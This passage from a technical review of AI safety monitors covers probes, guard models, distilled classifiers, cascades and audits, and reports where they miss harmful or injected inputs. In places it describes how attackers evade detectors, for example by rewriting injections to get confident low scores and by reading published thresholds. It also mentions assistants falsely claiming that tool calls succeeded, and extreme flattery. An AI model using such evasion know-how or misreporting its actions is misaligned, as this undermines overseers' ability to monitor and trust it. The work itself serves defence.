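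| Judge | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Estimated harmful prompts caught, public | Estimated harmful prompts caught, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84% | 37–44% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82% | 43–50% |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 66.2% | 27.6% | 48% | 22–30% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 33% | 24–32% |
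| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 59% | 47–55% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 22% | 19–27% |

The three judges that did best on public prompts were much worse at detecting harm in the other set. LlamaGuard-3-8B probably was not, since it caught only about a fifth of the harmful prompts in either set. Its accuracy fell 26 points almost entirely because the two sets have different mixes of prompts.

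Size doesn't explain the drop, since the three judges whose detection fell most are among the larger ones, and in two model families the smaller version had higher overall accuracy. But this is weak evidence that small judges are better. LlamaGuard-3-1B caught more harm than the 8-billion-parameter version partly because it flagged 36% of harmless prompts, against 3% for the larger model. Young also found that ShieldGemma-2B's accuracy varied by 20.7 points depending on the prompt template, more than the difference between the two ShieldGemma models.

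Young suspects that the judges saw the public prompts, or very similar ones, during training, but acknowledges that the data can't prove it. The new prompts may also be harder, since they use styles of attack that were expected to work. Some of the labels are debatable too. One of the paper's examples of a new prompt asks what security mechanisms protect against social engineering, which seems harmless when read alone. The result still matters to a provider choosing a teacher, since a student would probably learn its teacher's blind spots.

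### Typing errors

Some probes are sensitive to changes that most readers would barely notice. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) trained probes to detect malicious messages from the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, then added about three ordinary typing errors to each test message, mostly near the end. For a probe that read activations only at the last token of the user's message, recall at a 1% false positive rate fell from 97.4% to 85.4%. AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.9925, so a provider who checked only AUROC could have missed the problem.

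A typing error rotated the activation vector by an average of 43 to 56 degrees at the affected token, but the effect faded to less than 15% of its original size within about 10 tokens. A probe that reads one token soon after an error is therefore exposed to much of this change.

A more complex classifier reading the same token did no better, losing 12.5 points of recall compared with 12.0 for the simple one. Probes that read the whole message lost at most 0.5 points, but not all of them kept this advantage when the team put an error in every second word. An attention probe lost 3.8 points and a maximum-based probe lost 3.9, compared with 6.9 for the single-token probe, but a probe that gave equal weight to every token lost 16.8.

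David and colleagues also tried two repairs for the single-token probe. Adding random typing errors to its training data raised recall on the altered messages from 85.4% to 93.8%. Appending a fixed text of about 30 tokens to each message, and reading the activations at the end of that text, raised recall to 98.7%. The effect of the errors had mostly faded by that point in the text. This second repair may have worked better because it does not require predicting which errors users will make.

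The study used a language model to check whether the errors had changed the meaning of messages, and the model rated the intent as unchanged in 94.6% of pairs. A large judge of that kind would probably handle most such errors, but the study did not test one on the same task, so it doesn't show how many attacks one would catch.

### New datasets

The same probes lost much more accuracy on datasets they hadn't been trained on. David and colleagues trained each type of probe on 28 of their 29 datasets, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for every dataset. Even without typing errors, accuracy fell from above 99% to between 77% and 81%, depending on the type of probe. On the seven datasets that mixed harmful and harmless messages, the single-token probe's recall at a 1% false positive rate averaged 38.9%.

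A random split hides this weakness because a classifier can learn to recognise which dataset a prompt came from instead of whether it is harmful. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) used the same leave-one-out test on a collection of 18 datasets, six entirely malicious and five entirely harmless. In such a collection, a prompt's style or formatting often reveals its label.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) found an extreme version of this failure in *False Sense of Security*. They trained each probe on one harmless dataset, Alpaca, and one harmful dataset. The probes were at least 98.8% accurate on held-out examples from those datasets. The table shows how many prompts the probes caught in two harmful datasets not used in training. The "prompted" columns show how the same models did when asked to classify the prompts.

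| Monitored model | HarmBench, probes | HarmBench, prompted | AdvBench, probes | AdvBench, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 7.5–29.5% | 98.5% | 11.9–34.2% | 99.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.5–29.0% | 99.5% | 15.2–41.7% | 99.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2.0–30.5% | 96.5% | 2.3–43.4% | 99.4% |

The models could clearly identify the harm, so the probes failed because of what they had learned from their training data. Probes on larger models did not do better. On Llama-3.1-70B, for example, they caught only 0.5% to 13.0% of HarmBench.

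Wang and colleagues tested what the probes had learned by replacing the dangerous part of each harmful prompt with something innocent while keeping its grammar and length, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless prompts, but most of the false alarms disappeared when the team reworded them. The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of a set of harmless questions containing alarming words, such as "How do I kill a Python process?" They had apparently learned the phrasing of harmful prompts in the training data, along with certain trigger words.

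These probes had unusually narrow training data. One of the two harmful training sets, ForbiddenQuestions, consists of questions, while Alpaca consists mostly of instructions. A probe could therefore tell these two sets apart by grammar alone, then mistake the instructions in AdvBench for harmless ones. The better probes in the representation re-use study, which had more varied training data, did well on unfamiliar attacks. Wang and colleagues showed that probes can fail badly, but their result can't be used to estimate how a carefully trained probe would perform in practice.

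A fine-tuned text encoder can have the same problem. In *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*, Qiu and Li (2026) trained a small encoder separately on each of four datasets and tested each version on the other three. Their method classifies an input by whether it lies closer to typical harmful or typical harmless examples, which they call prototypes. They compared it with an ordinary classifier built on the same encoder.

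The ordinary classifier was 82% to 96% accurate on its own datasets but averaged 70.3% across the 12 transfers, and the prototype method averaged 71.9%. These averages are too high because some test prompts in two of the transfers also appeared in the data used to develop the detector. Without those two transfers, the ordinary classifier averages 66.1% and the prototype method 68.0%.

The prototype method was more accurate than the ordinary classifier, but it missed more harmful inputs, 26.1% compared with 16.7% across all 12 transfers. It gained accuracy by flagging fewer harmless inputs, 32.6% compared with 47.3%. The type of error also depended heavily on the datasets. The ordinary classifier missed 44% of harmful inputs in one transfer, while in another it missed 3% but flagged 91% of harmless ones. A provider therefore can't assume that a classifier will err toward flagging harmless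 inputs when the data is unfamiliar, or that a threshold chosen on one dataset will suit another.

Comparing a classifier only with its own earlier score can also mislead, because the alternatives may do no better on the same data. Qiu and Li tested Llama Guard 3 on the same four datasets without any further training, and its AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.73. The small classifier beat it in 7 of the 10 transfers that had no shared prompts, even though the data was unfamiliar to the classifier. A stronger judge would be harder to beat. In *Writerslogic at PAN 2026* (2026), an entry in a competition that included a safety classification task, a text encoder's F1 score fell from 0.834 in validation to 0.448 in the test, while a system built mainly on prompts to Claude Sonnet reached 0.66 on that test.

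### A changed policy

When a provider changes its policy, it has to retrain a probe or an ordinary text encoder. A fine-tuned language model can receive the new policy as input, but may ignore it. *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?* (Martin and Roger, 2026) studied this in Qwen3 models with 8 to 235 billion parameters. Each model received a written criterion and a conversation, and output a single token, 1 or 0.

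Models trained on a narrow task failed in two ways. In "sticking", the model keeps doing the task it was trained on when asked to do another. After training on conversations about cyberattacks, a model asked whether the user was French tended to answer yes when the conversation was harmful, though it had answered correctly before training. In "overflowing", the model applies a narrow criterion too broadly. A model trained to flag only cyber harm also flagged chemical harm and misinformation, though its prompt still asked only about cyberattacks.

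Both failures probably occur because a model trained with the same criterion in every example can get the right answers without reading the criterion. The question about French users is far from any realistic policy change, but overflowing is closer to what a provider might encounter. For example, a provider that wanted to block help with cyberattacks but permit chemistry questions could end up blocking both. Alloula and colleagues found a milder version of this problem in untrained judges that were given unusual safety policies.

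Training on one task can also help with another. Martin and Roger trained a model to detect cyber harm, then asked it to identify AI agents that took dangerous actions nobody had requested. This produced 75% of the improvement they got by training directly on agent transcripts. Less similar training tasks helped less. Adding cyber examples to a small set of agent transcripts kept improving results even when the cyber examples outnumbered the transcripts by 14 to 1. Rewording the criterion made no difference. These models could therefore handle a modest change of task, but they kept applying the criterion they were trained on when the new one was completely different and the conversations still looked like the training data.

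General training in following instructions largely fixed both failures, but the order of training mattered. Each classification example contributed one token to the training loss, compared with an average of about 4,000 for an instruction-following example. One experiment used 3,000 classification examples and 200,000 instruction examples, so classification supplied only 3,000 of about 800 million tokens. When Martin and Roger shuffled the two together, the classification examples had little influence on training, and much of their benefit disappeared. At all three model sizes they tested, models trained on classification first and instructions afterwards performed about as well as those trained on classification alone. Giving the classification examples more weight in the loss also worked.

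These experiments used synthetic conversations and other existing labels, not a judge's verdicts. But a provider could train in the same order when distilling a judge into a smaller language model. The student would then keep more of the judge's ability to follow an edited policy, but it would take more compute to run than a probe.

### Small size or narrow training data

Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) compared distilled classifiers of different sizes in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*. They trained the classifiers on the same narrow data, about 85,000 conversations that another model had scored for harm. They deliberately left out seven kinds of failure, including jailbreaks, extreme flattery and lying about the use of software tools. The classifiers' recall on these failures averaged 39%.

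Larger classifiers did better, but adding detectors that flag unfamiliar inputs raised recall to 45%, a bigger gain than from using a classifier with 20 times as many parameters. In the training data, every call to a software tool succeeded, and every conversation containing one was labelled safe. The classifier learned to treat tool calls as safe, so it missed a case in which a call failed and the assistant claimed it had worked. Using a larger classifier has limited value in such cases, because the training data contains no examples that would correct the mistake. The test is demanding, though, because several of these failures involve a new definition of harm as well as unfamiliar text.

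Narrow training data also explains most of the losses on long prompts and new datasets. Kramár and colleagues nearly eliminated the attention probe's misses on long attacks by adding long prompts to its training data, without making the probe larger. The selected probe nearly matched this result by combining scores differently, without more data or much more computation. In the typing-error study, performance depended on which tokens the probe read, and a more complex classifier at the same token didn't help. The failures in *False Sense of Security* also persisted when Wang and colleagues monitored larger models or used more complex probes.

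Size is a more plausible explanation for the losses on multi-turn attacks and hidden requests. Flash missed about half as many of these as the smaller Flash Lite, and the selected probe was close to Flash Lite on both. Detecting such attacks may require combining clues from different parts of a conversation, which a larger model can do better. But Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most expensive of the three judges, missed more than Flash (20.9% of multi-turn attacks and 33.9% of red-team prompts). Pro also flagged fewer harmless security questions, which suggests that it applied a stricter standard for what counts as an attack.

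The probes' training data also included only 41 multi-turn attacks and no stories. Adding long prompts to the attention probe's training data lowered its miss rate only from 35.9% to 29.3% on multi-turn attacks and from 43.4% to 35.5% on red-team prompts, but long prompts are not examples of either. A direct test would be to train the same probe on several thousand escalating conversations and hidden requests, then compare it with Flash on new ones at an equal false positive rate. If the gap remained, the probe's limited capacity would probably be the cause.

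## Whether a small classifier's failures can be detected

A classifier's score can help detect a miss only if the score is near the threshold. Suppose a provider flags every conversation that scores above 0.5. A harmful conversation that scores 0.45 is an uncertain miss, and the provider could catch it by having a better judge check everything between 0.3 and 0.5. If the harmful conversation scores 0.01, it is a confident miss, and the provider couldn't find it by score without reviewing most of its ordinary traffic, because most harmless conversations score about the same.

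### Calibration

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of all the verdicts it gives with 90% confidence, 90% should be correct. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts verdicts into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

ECE = Σ (n_b ÷ N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of verdicts in bin b, and N is the total. Suppose a classifier gives 800 verdicts with 95% confidence, of which 85% are right, and 200 verdicts with 65% confidence, of which 65% are right. Its ECE is 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0, or 8%.

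In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024), Liu, Huang and colleagues measured the expected calibration error (ECE) of nine dedicated judges, or guard models, on 12 benchmarks. The team considers an ECE above 10% poor, and the lowest averages were 14.4% for prompts (WildGuard) and 11.4% for responses (MD-Judge). Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard gave most of their verdicts with over 90% confidence, far more often than their accuracy justified.

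Calibration was worse on jailbreak prompts, where WildGuard had an F1 score of 92.8% but an ECE of 34.9%. Most of that calibration error must be underconfidence, meaning that verdicts were right more often than WildGuard's confidence implied. An F1 score of 92.8% is possible only if at least 86.6% of verdicts are right, so overconfidence can account for at most 13.4 points of the error. A high ECE therefore doesn't show that a classifier makes confident misses.

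A low expected calibration error (ECE) doesn't rule out missed harm. Suppose a service has 100 harmful conversations per million, and a classifier gives every conversation a harm score of 0.0001. It would be 99.99% confident that each one was harmless and right 99.99% of the time, so its ECE would be zero, but it would miss all the harmful conversations.

### What temperature scaling repairs

The standard fix for overconfidence is temperature scaling, which divides a classifier's raw scores by a temperature fitted on labelled data. Liu and colleagues fitted a temperature for each judge on one small benchmark and applied it to the other benchmarks. Average ECE on responses fell by 0.5 to 3.3 points for eight of the nine judges but rose for MD-Judge. On prompts, no average changed by more than 2.2 points. Every average ECE was still at least 14%.

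Even perfect temperature scaling would not help a provider find the harmful conversations its classifier misses, because dividing every raw score by the same number doesn't change how the conversations rank. If a harmful conversation ranked below 900,000 harmless ones before scaling, a reviewer working down the list from the top would still have to get through those 900,000 first.

More recent judges remain overconfident. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan et al., 2026) reports average ECEs between 8.8% and 25.8% for 13 judges. Llama Guard 3 averaged 9.5%, compared with 16.1% on prompts and 24.0% on responses in the older study, so calibration depends heavily on the test data. The paper also counts wrong verdicts given with over 90% confidence, which is a more useful measure for a provider. Qwen3Guard was among the best judges at ranking cases but made many of these errors.

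The team's own 8-billion-parameter judge, LLaDA-Guard, had the lowest ECE. It hides parts of the text and tests whether they are easier to reconstruct under the label "safe" or "unsafe", whereas ordinary judges predict a label from the text. Because the method has to account for the whole passage, it can't base its verdict on one telling phrase alone. When Lek and colleagues revealed prompts to ordinary judges a tenth at a time, the scores often jumped from low to nearly certain as soon as an alarming phrase appeared.

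### Confident misses in small detectors

Small detectors can be just as confident when no alarming phrase appears. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) tested three small classifiers that detect prompt injection, an instruction hidden in a document or email to divert the AI model that reads it. Biswas set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of harmless standalone prompts, then kept it fixed on other kinds of input.

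The detectors missed between 1% and 97% of attacks, depending on the detector and the type of attack. Where there were enough misses to measure, the average confidence that a missed attack was harmless was at least 99%. This is partly because the thresholds were so low, between 0.004 and 0.028, that any missed attack had to score below 0.028. But the missed attacks averaged only 0.001 to 0.007, so most scored well below their thresholds.

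Stronger evidence is that no band of the detectors' scores would have separated the attacks from harmless documents. For hidden instructions that changed a model's behaviour without containing anything harmful, the detectors' AUROC was between 0.42 and 0.63, close to guessing. When Biswas used the harmless documents from the same test to reset the thresholds to a 1% false positive rate, the detectors still missed 68% to 100% of hidden instructions, harmful or not.

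Expected calibration error (ECE) did not reveal the problem when measured over all inputs. On hidden instructions with harmful content, one detector had an ECE of 6.2% overall but 90.7% on the attacks alone. This can happen because, as Biswas proved, *m* confident misses among *N* inputs add at most *m*/*N* to the overall ECE. In the hypothetical service, ten missed conversations out of a million would add at most 0.001 percentage points. A provider should therefore measure calibration separately on harmful cases.

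Biswas also prompted a 7-billion-parameter language model to act as a judge. It missed 80.5% of the instructions that changed behaviour without harmful content, again with near-total confidence. But its AUROC on them was 0.91, and it flagged only 0.1% of harmless documents, so a provider could catch many more of these instructions by lowering the judge's threshold. The small detectors would need better training.

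An attacker can also make a classifier's misses more confident. When an automated system rewrote injections to lower their detector scores, one detector's miss rate rose from 59.3% to 98.9%. The rewriting also weakened the attacks, and only 15.4% passed the detector and still worked on the target model.

### Teacher and student confidence

Few studies directly compare a safety judge's confidence with that of a student trained on its labels. The closest evidence comes from comparisons of models of different sizes. Lek and colleagues found that Qwen3Guard's average expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 16.6% with 0.6 billion parameters to 14.2% with 4 billion and 13.8% with 8 billion. ShieldGemma's ECE did not fall steadily with size. It was 19.8% with 2 billion parameters, 11.9% with 9 billion and 16.1% with 27 billion. Biswas tested two detectors from the same family, with 86 million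 and 22 million parameters. On standalone prompts, the smaller one missed 84% of attacks and the larger one 53%, but both were almost equally confident in their misses.

The choice between hard and soft training labels could matter more than the student's size. Suppose a judge scores a group of similar harmful conversations at 0.45, just below its threshold of 0.5. Hard labels mark them all as harmless, so the student learns to score them near 0. With soft labels, it learns to score them near 0.45, where a check on borderline scores would find them. Hard labels can therefore make the student confident about misses that the judge was uncertain about. This follows from the loss function but still needs to be tested, by training two students on the same cases, one with each type of label, and comparing their scores on harmful conversations that both miss.

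Soft labels help only if the judge's confidence is informative, and some evidence suggests it often isn't. *ObjexMT* (2025) asked large models to identify the attacker's aim in multi-turn jailbreaks and state their confidence. Among answers given with at least 90% confidence, Claude Sonnet 4, the best calibrated model, was wrong 14.9% of the time, and a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was wrong 47.7% of the time. Newer models may do better, and identifying an attacker's aim is harder than deciding whether a conversation is harmful.

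In *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (2026), people rechecked 10% of a safety classifier's verdicts on 12 models' replies. The classifier's average confidence on a model's replies correlated only weakly with its agreement with people (0.31, not statistically significant with 12 models). Agreement was lowest for the models that were easiest to attack.

### From a good ranking to a usable alarm

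A score can rank cases well and still not give a provider a usable alarm. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) tested this for activation probes on four tasks: predicting whether an input is high-stakes, whether a model will refuse a request, whether an agent will carry out an injected instruction, and whether a web agent will fail its task. None of the probes was distilled from a safety judge, but distilled classifiers face the same statistical problem.

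Gao set each threshold before testing, using separate harmless cases, to keep the false positive rate within a limit of 5% or 10% with 95% confidence. The first two rows of the table are for monitors that combine a probe with information from the text, and the others are for probes alone.

| Task | AUROC | Caught, 5% budget | Caught, 10% budget | Actual false positive rate, 10% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
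| High-stakes inputs | 0.957 | 64.2% | 74.2% | 2.3% |
| Refusals | 0.935 | 71.9% | 78.2% | 9.1% |
| Injected instructions, averaged activations | 0.922 | 0% | 10.5% | 0% |
| Injected instructions, last token | 0.803 | 5.3% | 52.6% | 18.7% |
| Web agent failures | 0.874 | no valid threshold | no valid threshold | – |

The injection probe that averaged activations had an AUROC of 0.922 but caught none of 38 cases when false alarms were limited to 5% of harmless cases. Part of the discrepancy arises because Gao ran each case ten times and computed this AUROC over single attempts, but counted alarms by case. A harmless case then has ten chances to set off a false alarm. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance, the rate per case would be 1 − 0.95^10, or 40%. Keeping the rate per case within 5% therefore requires a much stricter threshold. The same applies when a provider's classifier scores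 every step of a long agent session but the provider counts interrupted sessions.

The web agent task had too few harmless cases to set any threshold. Gao had 23, but the 10% false positive budget needs at least 29 and the 5% budget needs 59. To see why, suppose a provider sets its threshold at the highest score among *m* independent harmless cases. If more than 5% of all harmless cases score higher than that, the chance that none of the *m* did is at most 0.95^*m*, which first drops below 5% at *m* = 59. For the 0.1% false positive rate used for some production classifiers, the minimum is 2,995 cases.

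Small samples also make thresholds stricter than necessary. The high-stakes monitor had 69 harmless cases for calibration and flagged only 0.7% of harmless inputs when the target was 5%, so some of its misses came from the strict threshold rather than poor ranking. On the injection task the threshold was too loose, and the last-token probe flagged 18.7% of harmless cases instead of the intended 10%. That difference is too large to be chance, so the test cases must have differed from the calibration cases.

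A provider would notice a jump in false alarms in live traffic, because nearly all traffic is harmless and the total number of flags would rise. A jump in misses would hardly change that total. *Conf-Guard* (2026) controls misses more directly by calibrating its jailbreak thresholds on malicious conversations. Its results became stable with a moderate number of these conversations (the tests used 5 to 100), but the guarantee from this calibration covers only attacks that resemble the calibration set.

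### Disagreement as a warning

A provider can look for misses by running the original judge on a sample of live traffic and comparing its verdicts with the student's. This can reveal three of the four sources of loss described earlier. If the student is too small, the judge will catch cases the student misses. Their verdicts will also differ if the student sees only fragments while the judge sees whole conversations, or if the policy has changed and the judge is given the new one. But the comparison can't reveal errors the student learned from the judge. Finding those requires human labels or a judge that makes different mistakes.

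The provider should count disagreements only among conversations the judge labels harmful, since overall agreement means little when harm is so rare. People should also review the disagreements, because the student is sometimes right. Alfano and colleagues found this when they checked the Iris probe's apparent false alarms.

Two small classifiers built in different ways, such as a probe and a text encoder, take little enough compute to run and compare on all traffic. The comparison reveals fewer failures when they miss the same cases. If each misses 10% of harmful conversations and their misses are independent, both miss only 1%, and they disagree on 18%. If their misses are identical, both miss the full 10% and they never disagree on a harmful conversation. A low rate of disagreement can therefore mean that both classifiers work well or that they miss the same conversations.

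In Biswas's experiments, all three detectors and the language-model judge missed most of the hidden instructions that had no harmful content, so comparing them would have exposed few of those attacks. Disagreement between the detectors and the judge would have been a useful warning when the attacks also contained text meant to mislead the judge. The judge's miss rate rose from 70.8% to 80.9%, while the miss rates of two small detectors fell from 55.7% to 4.3% and from 68.1% to 18.6%, apparently because the detectors classified the added text as an injection.

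False alarms also cause disagreements, and in ordinary traffic they cause more of them than real misses do. If each classifier independently flags 1% of harmless conversations, the two disagree on about 19,800 harmless conversations and 18 harmful ones in the hypothetical service. An expensive judge could check those roughly 20,000 conversations for 2% of the cost of checking everything, but there are too many for people to check.

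### Unfamiliar inputs and unhappy users

Another option is to test whether an input resembles the training data, whatever the classifier's score. This could detect a new language, an unusual format or a much longer conversation, including some harmful inputs that the classifier confidently scores as safe. It can't detect a harmful request in a familiar style, and it will flag harmless users who write in unusual ways. In Feng and colleagues' experiments, adding such tests helped a little, but more than half of the failures on unfamiliar inputs still went undetected.

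Unfamiliarity is also a poor predictor of failure. Biswas trained a model to distinguish the standalone attacks from three other kinds of attack. It separated all three almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.99, even though the detectors missed only 1% to 14% of one kind, a set of jailbreaks. A provider relying on this test would have treated those jailbreaks as no less dangerous than the hidden instructions, most of which the detectors missed.

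Users' reactions provide a signal that doesn't depend on the classifier. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, describes how OpenAI uses signs of worsening user sentiment to choose conversations for reasoning models to inspect. This can find problems that no one had trained a classifier to recognise. It suits cases where the AI model has failed the user, but is much less useful for detecting deliberate misuse, because someone who gets the harmful help they wanted has no reason to complain.

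### The arithmetic of random audits

A random audit can find any kind of miss, including a confident one, provided that the auditor recognises it. The difficulty is how many conversations it takes. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is harmful and the classifier misses 20% of these. There is then one miss per 50,000 conversations. The chance that an audit of *n* conversations includes at least one is

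1 − (1 − 1/50,000)^n

If a classifier misses a harmful conversation once in every 50,000 conversations, an audit of about 150,000 would contain three misses on average and have a 95% chance of containing at least one. A provider that handles a million conversations a day and audits 1% of them would take 15 days to audit that many, and about 300 harmful conversations would get past the classifier in that time. If auditing a conversation cost as much as producing it, this would add about 1% to the cost of the service.

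Measuring the miss rate also takes far more conversations than finding one miss. To estimate the number of misses to within about 25%, a provider would need to find roughly 60 of them, which would take 3 million conversations.

The judge's errors increase the work an audit requires. If the judge catches 75% of the misses it examines, the audit needs 200,000 conversations instead of 150,000. If it wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations, people reviewing an audit of 150,000 have to separate about 1,500 false alarms from the three real misses. If the judge misses the same kinds of harmful conversations as the student, auditing more conversations won't reveal those failures.

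OpenAI already has judges grade samples of this size, though to measure how its models behave rather than what its classifiers miss. In a post on its alignment blog, OpenAI describes using GPT-5 Thinking to grade new responses to about 100,000 WildChat conversations for 19 kinds of undesirable behaviour. It compared the results with rates in production, which it estimated from at least about 200,000 conversations per model. In the example above, a sample of 200,000 would have a 98% chance of including at least one miss.

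### Choosing what to audit

Auditing the highest-scoring unflagged conversations can find misses with much less work, but only misses the classifier was uncertain about. In the table, a service has 20 misses in a million unflagged conversations, and the provider draws its audit sample only from the 1% with the highest scores.

| Share of misses in the top 1% | Rate of misses there | Audits for a 95% chance of finding one |
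|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 50,000 | about 150,000 |
| None | 0 | impossible |

In the first row, the audit is 50 times more efficient than random sampling because the top 1% of conversations contains 50% of the misses. In the last row, every audit finds no misses even though the classifier misses just as much harm. Attackers who learn to get very low scores would make a service's situation more like the last row, so a provider can't treat a clean audit of borderline scores as evidence that the classifier works.

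Sampling both groups at different rates is safer. For example, the provider could audit 30% of the high-scoring conversations and 0.3% of the rest. Each miss found in the first group would represent about 3 misses, and each one in the second about 333. Weighting the counts this way gives an unbiased estimate of total misses, apart from the auditor's own errors. However, a single miss found in the second group would change the estimate a lot. *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* recommends something similar for tests of small models, with people checking at least 10% of replies, chosen partly by classifier confidence. That is practical for a test with thousands of replies, but a service with a million conversations a day would need 100,000 human reviews a day.

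A provider can also train a separate classifier to choose what to audit. OpenAI's LASER (Logistic Augmented Sampling over Embeddings, Recursively) combines logistic classifiers with reasoning models to find the conversations most useful for safety evaluations. Embeddings are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. A logistic classifier turns a weighted sum of these numbers into a probability, which takes very little compute. The name suggests a loop in which the logistic classifier picks likely cases, a reasoning model judges them, and the results guide the next round of sampling.

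A loop like this could find misses that the deployed classifier scores near zero, because it would rank conversations by their similarity to known misses rather than by that classifier's score. If it raised the rate of misses in the sample from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 500, about 1,500 judgments would give a 95% chance of finding one. But it would need a few known misses to start from, and it would tend to find more of the same kind. A type of attack that resembled none of them would still have to turn up in a random sample first.

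## How cascades escalate uncertain cases

By the time an audit finds a miss, the harm may already have happened. A cascade runs the expensive judge on live conversations, but only those that a cheap first stage selects. The selection rule determines how much the cascade costs to run and limits how much harm it can catch.

### Two designs

In one-sided escalation, the first stage has a single, low threshold. Conversations that score above it go to the judge, which alone decides whether to block them, and the rest pass without further checks. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes a version for text that a model is still writing. An alarm goes off at the first step whose safety score falls below a fixed limit, and it can trigger a check by a stronger verifier.

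Band escalation uses two thresholds, and the judge sees only what falls between them. Kramár and colleagues built their Gemini cascade this way. For a first-stage score s, the rule is:

- if s ≤ τ₁, pass the conversation
- if τ₁ < s < τ₂, use the judge's verdict
- if s ≥ τ₂, flag the conversation

Some vendors publish their thresholds, so attackers can read them too. According to *Same Attack, Different Judge* (2026), the company TypeSafe recommends reviewing an input when its probability of harm reaches 0.35 and acting on it at 0.70.

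### Cost and recall

Let c₁ be the cost of running the first stage on one conversation, c₂ the cost of one call to the judge, and e the share of conversations escalated. The average cost per conversation is

c₁ + e · c₂

When the first stage is a probe, the cascade's cost depends almost entirely on e, the fraction of traffic escalated. Kramár and colleagues put the cost of their probes at less than a ten-thousandth of a language model's, so escalating 10% of traffic costs about 10% as much as sending everything to the judge. If the first stage is a small language model that costs 2% as much as the judge, the total at the same escalation rate is 12%.

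In the one-sided design, a harmful conversation has to get past two tests before the system stops it. The first stage must escalate it, and the judge must then recognise it. Recall is therefore

first-stage recall × the judge's recall on the cases it receives

If the first stage escalates 95% of harmful conversations and the judge catches 90% of those, the cascade catches 85.5%. The 90% must be measured on escalated conversations, since the judge's recall on all harmful conversations may be different. Suppose the judge would miss 10 of 100 harmful conversations if it saw them all, and the first stage misses 5. The cascade catches 90 if those 5 are among the judge's 10, and 85 if the two sets don't overlap.

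False positive rates multiply in the same way. If the first stage escalates 10% of harmless conversations and the judge flags 1% of those, the overall false positive rate is 0.1%.

In the band design, recall also includes the cases that the first stage flags outright:

share flagged outright + share in the band × the judge's recall within the band

Suppose 60% of harmful conversations score above the upper threshold and 35% fall in the band. If the judge again catches 90% of what it receives, recall is 60% + 35% × 90%, or 91.5%. This is 6 points higher than in the one-sided design, because the judge no longer reviews the 60% and so can't wrongly clear any of them. But the judge also can't correct the first stage's false alarms above the upper threshold. If only 0.1% of harmless conversations score that high, the hypothetical service with a million conversations a day would flag about 1,000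 harmless conversations daily without review, alongside 60 harmful ones.

The band saves little money when harm is rare. In this example, the one-sided design sends the judge about 100,100 conversations a day, and the band design sends about 99,000, or 1% fewer. On a test set with 100 harmful and 100 harmless conversations, the one-sided design would send 105 and the band design 45. Balanced benchmarks can therefore greatly overstate how much a band would save in production.

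### Buying recall with a lower threshold

Neither design reviews a harmful conversation that scores below the lower threshold. In the example, 5% of harmful conversations score below it, so recall cannot exceed 95% even with a perfect judge. The provider can lower the threshold, but each reduction tends to cost more than the last. The figures in this table are hypothetical and leave out the small cost of the first stage.

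| Harmful conversations escalated | Harmless conversations escalated | Cost relative to judging everything | Recall if the judge catches 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | 1% | 72.0% |
| 95% | 10% | 10% | 85.5% |
| 99% | 40% | 40% | 89.1% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 90.0% |

Moving from the first row to the second raises recall by 13.5 points and adds 9% of the judge's full cost. Moving from the second to the third raises recall by another 3.6 points and adds a further 30% of that cost.

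A probe that is too inaccurate to block users directly can still be useful as the first stage of a cascade. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues looked for conversations that could have serious real-world consequences, such as requests for medical advice. Their best probe caught 43% of these at a false positive rate of 1%, compared with 55% for the best language-model monitor. It caught far more at false positive rates of 20% to 40%. Those rates would be too high if every flag interrupted a user, but in a cascade a false alarm from the probe only triggers a call to the judge.

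The best thresholds depend on what each kind of error costs. Let p be the true probability that a conversation with a given score is harmful, M the cost of a miss, F the cost of a false alarm, and c the cost of calling a judge that is always right. Passing the conversation costs p · M on average, flagging it costs (1 − p) · F, and escalating it costs c. Escalation is the cheapest choice when

c/M < p < 1 − c/F

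If a miss costs as much as 10,000 judge calls and a false alarm as much as 20, the band runs from 0.0001 to 0.95. In the hypothetical service, one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, so the judge would review every conversation with above-average risk, up to the 0.95 limit. A band centred on 0.5 would be badly placed. The calculation also requires an accurate p, which a poorly calibrated classifier may not provide.

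### The Gemini cascade

Kramár and colleagues first tried escalating cases that scored within a symmetric band around the probe's own threshold. They considered this suboptimal, then searched all pairs of thresholds on validation data. On their weighted measure of error, which counts false alarms on ordinary traffic most heavily, the selected probe alone scored 2.64% and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 2.04%. Deferring to Flash in about 8% of cases brought the error below both.

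The study also reports that a cascade can beat Flash alone at roughly one fiftieth of Flash's cost. If all Flash calls cost about the same, this must be a different setting from the one that defers 8% of cases, which by the cost formula costs about one twelfth as much as using Flash on everything. One fiftieth corresponds to deferring about 2%. The confidence intervals are wide and overlap for most settings, so the evidence that the cascade matches Flash at a small fraction of the cost is better than the evidence that it beats Flash.

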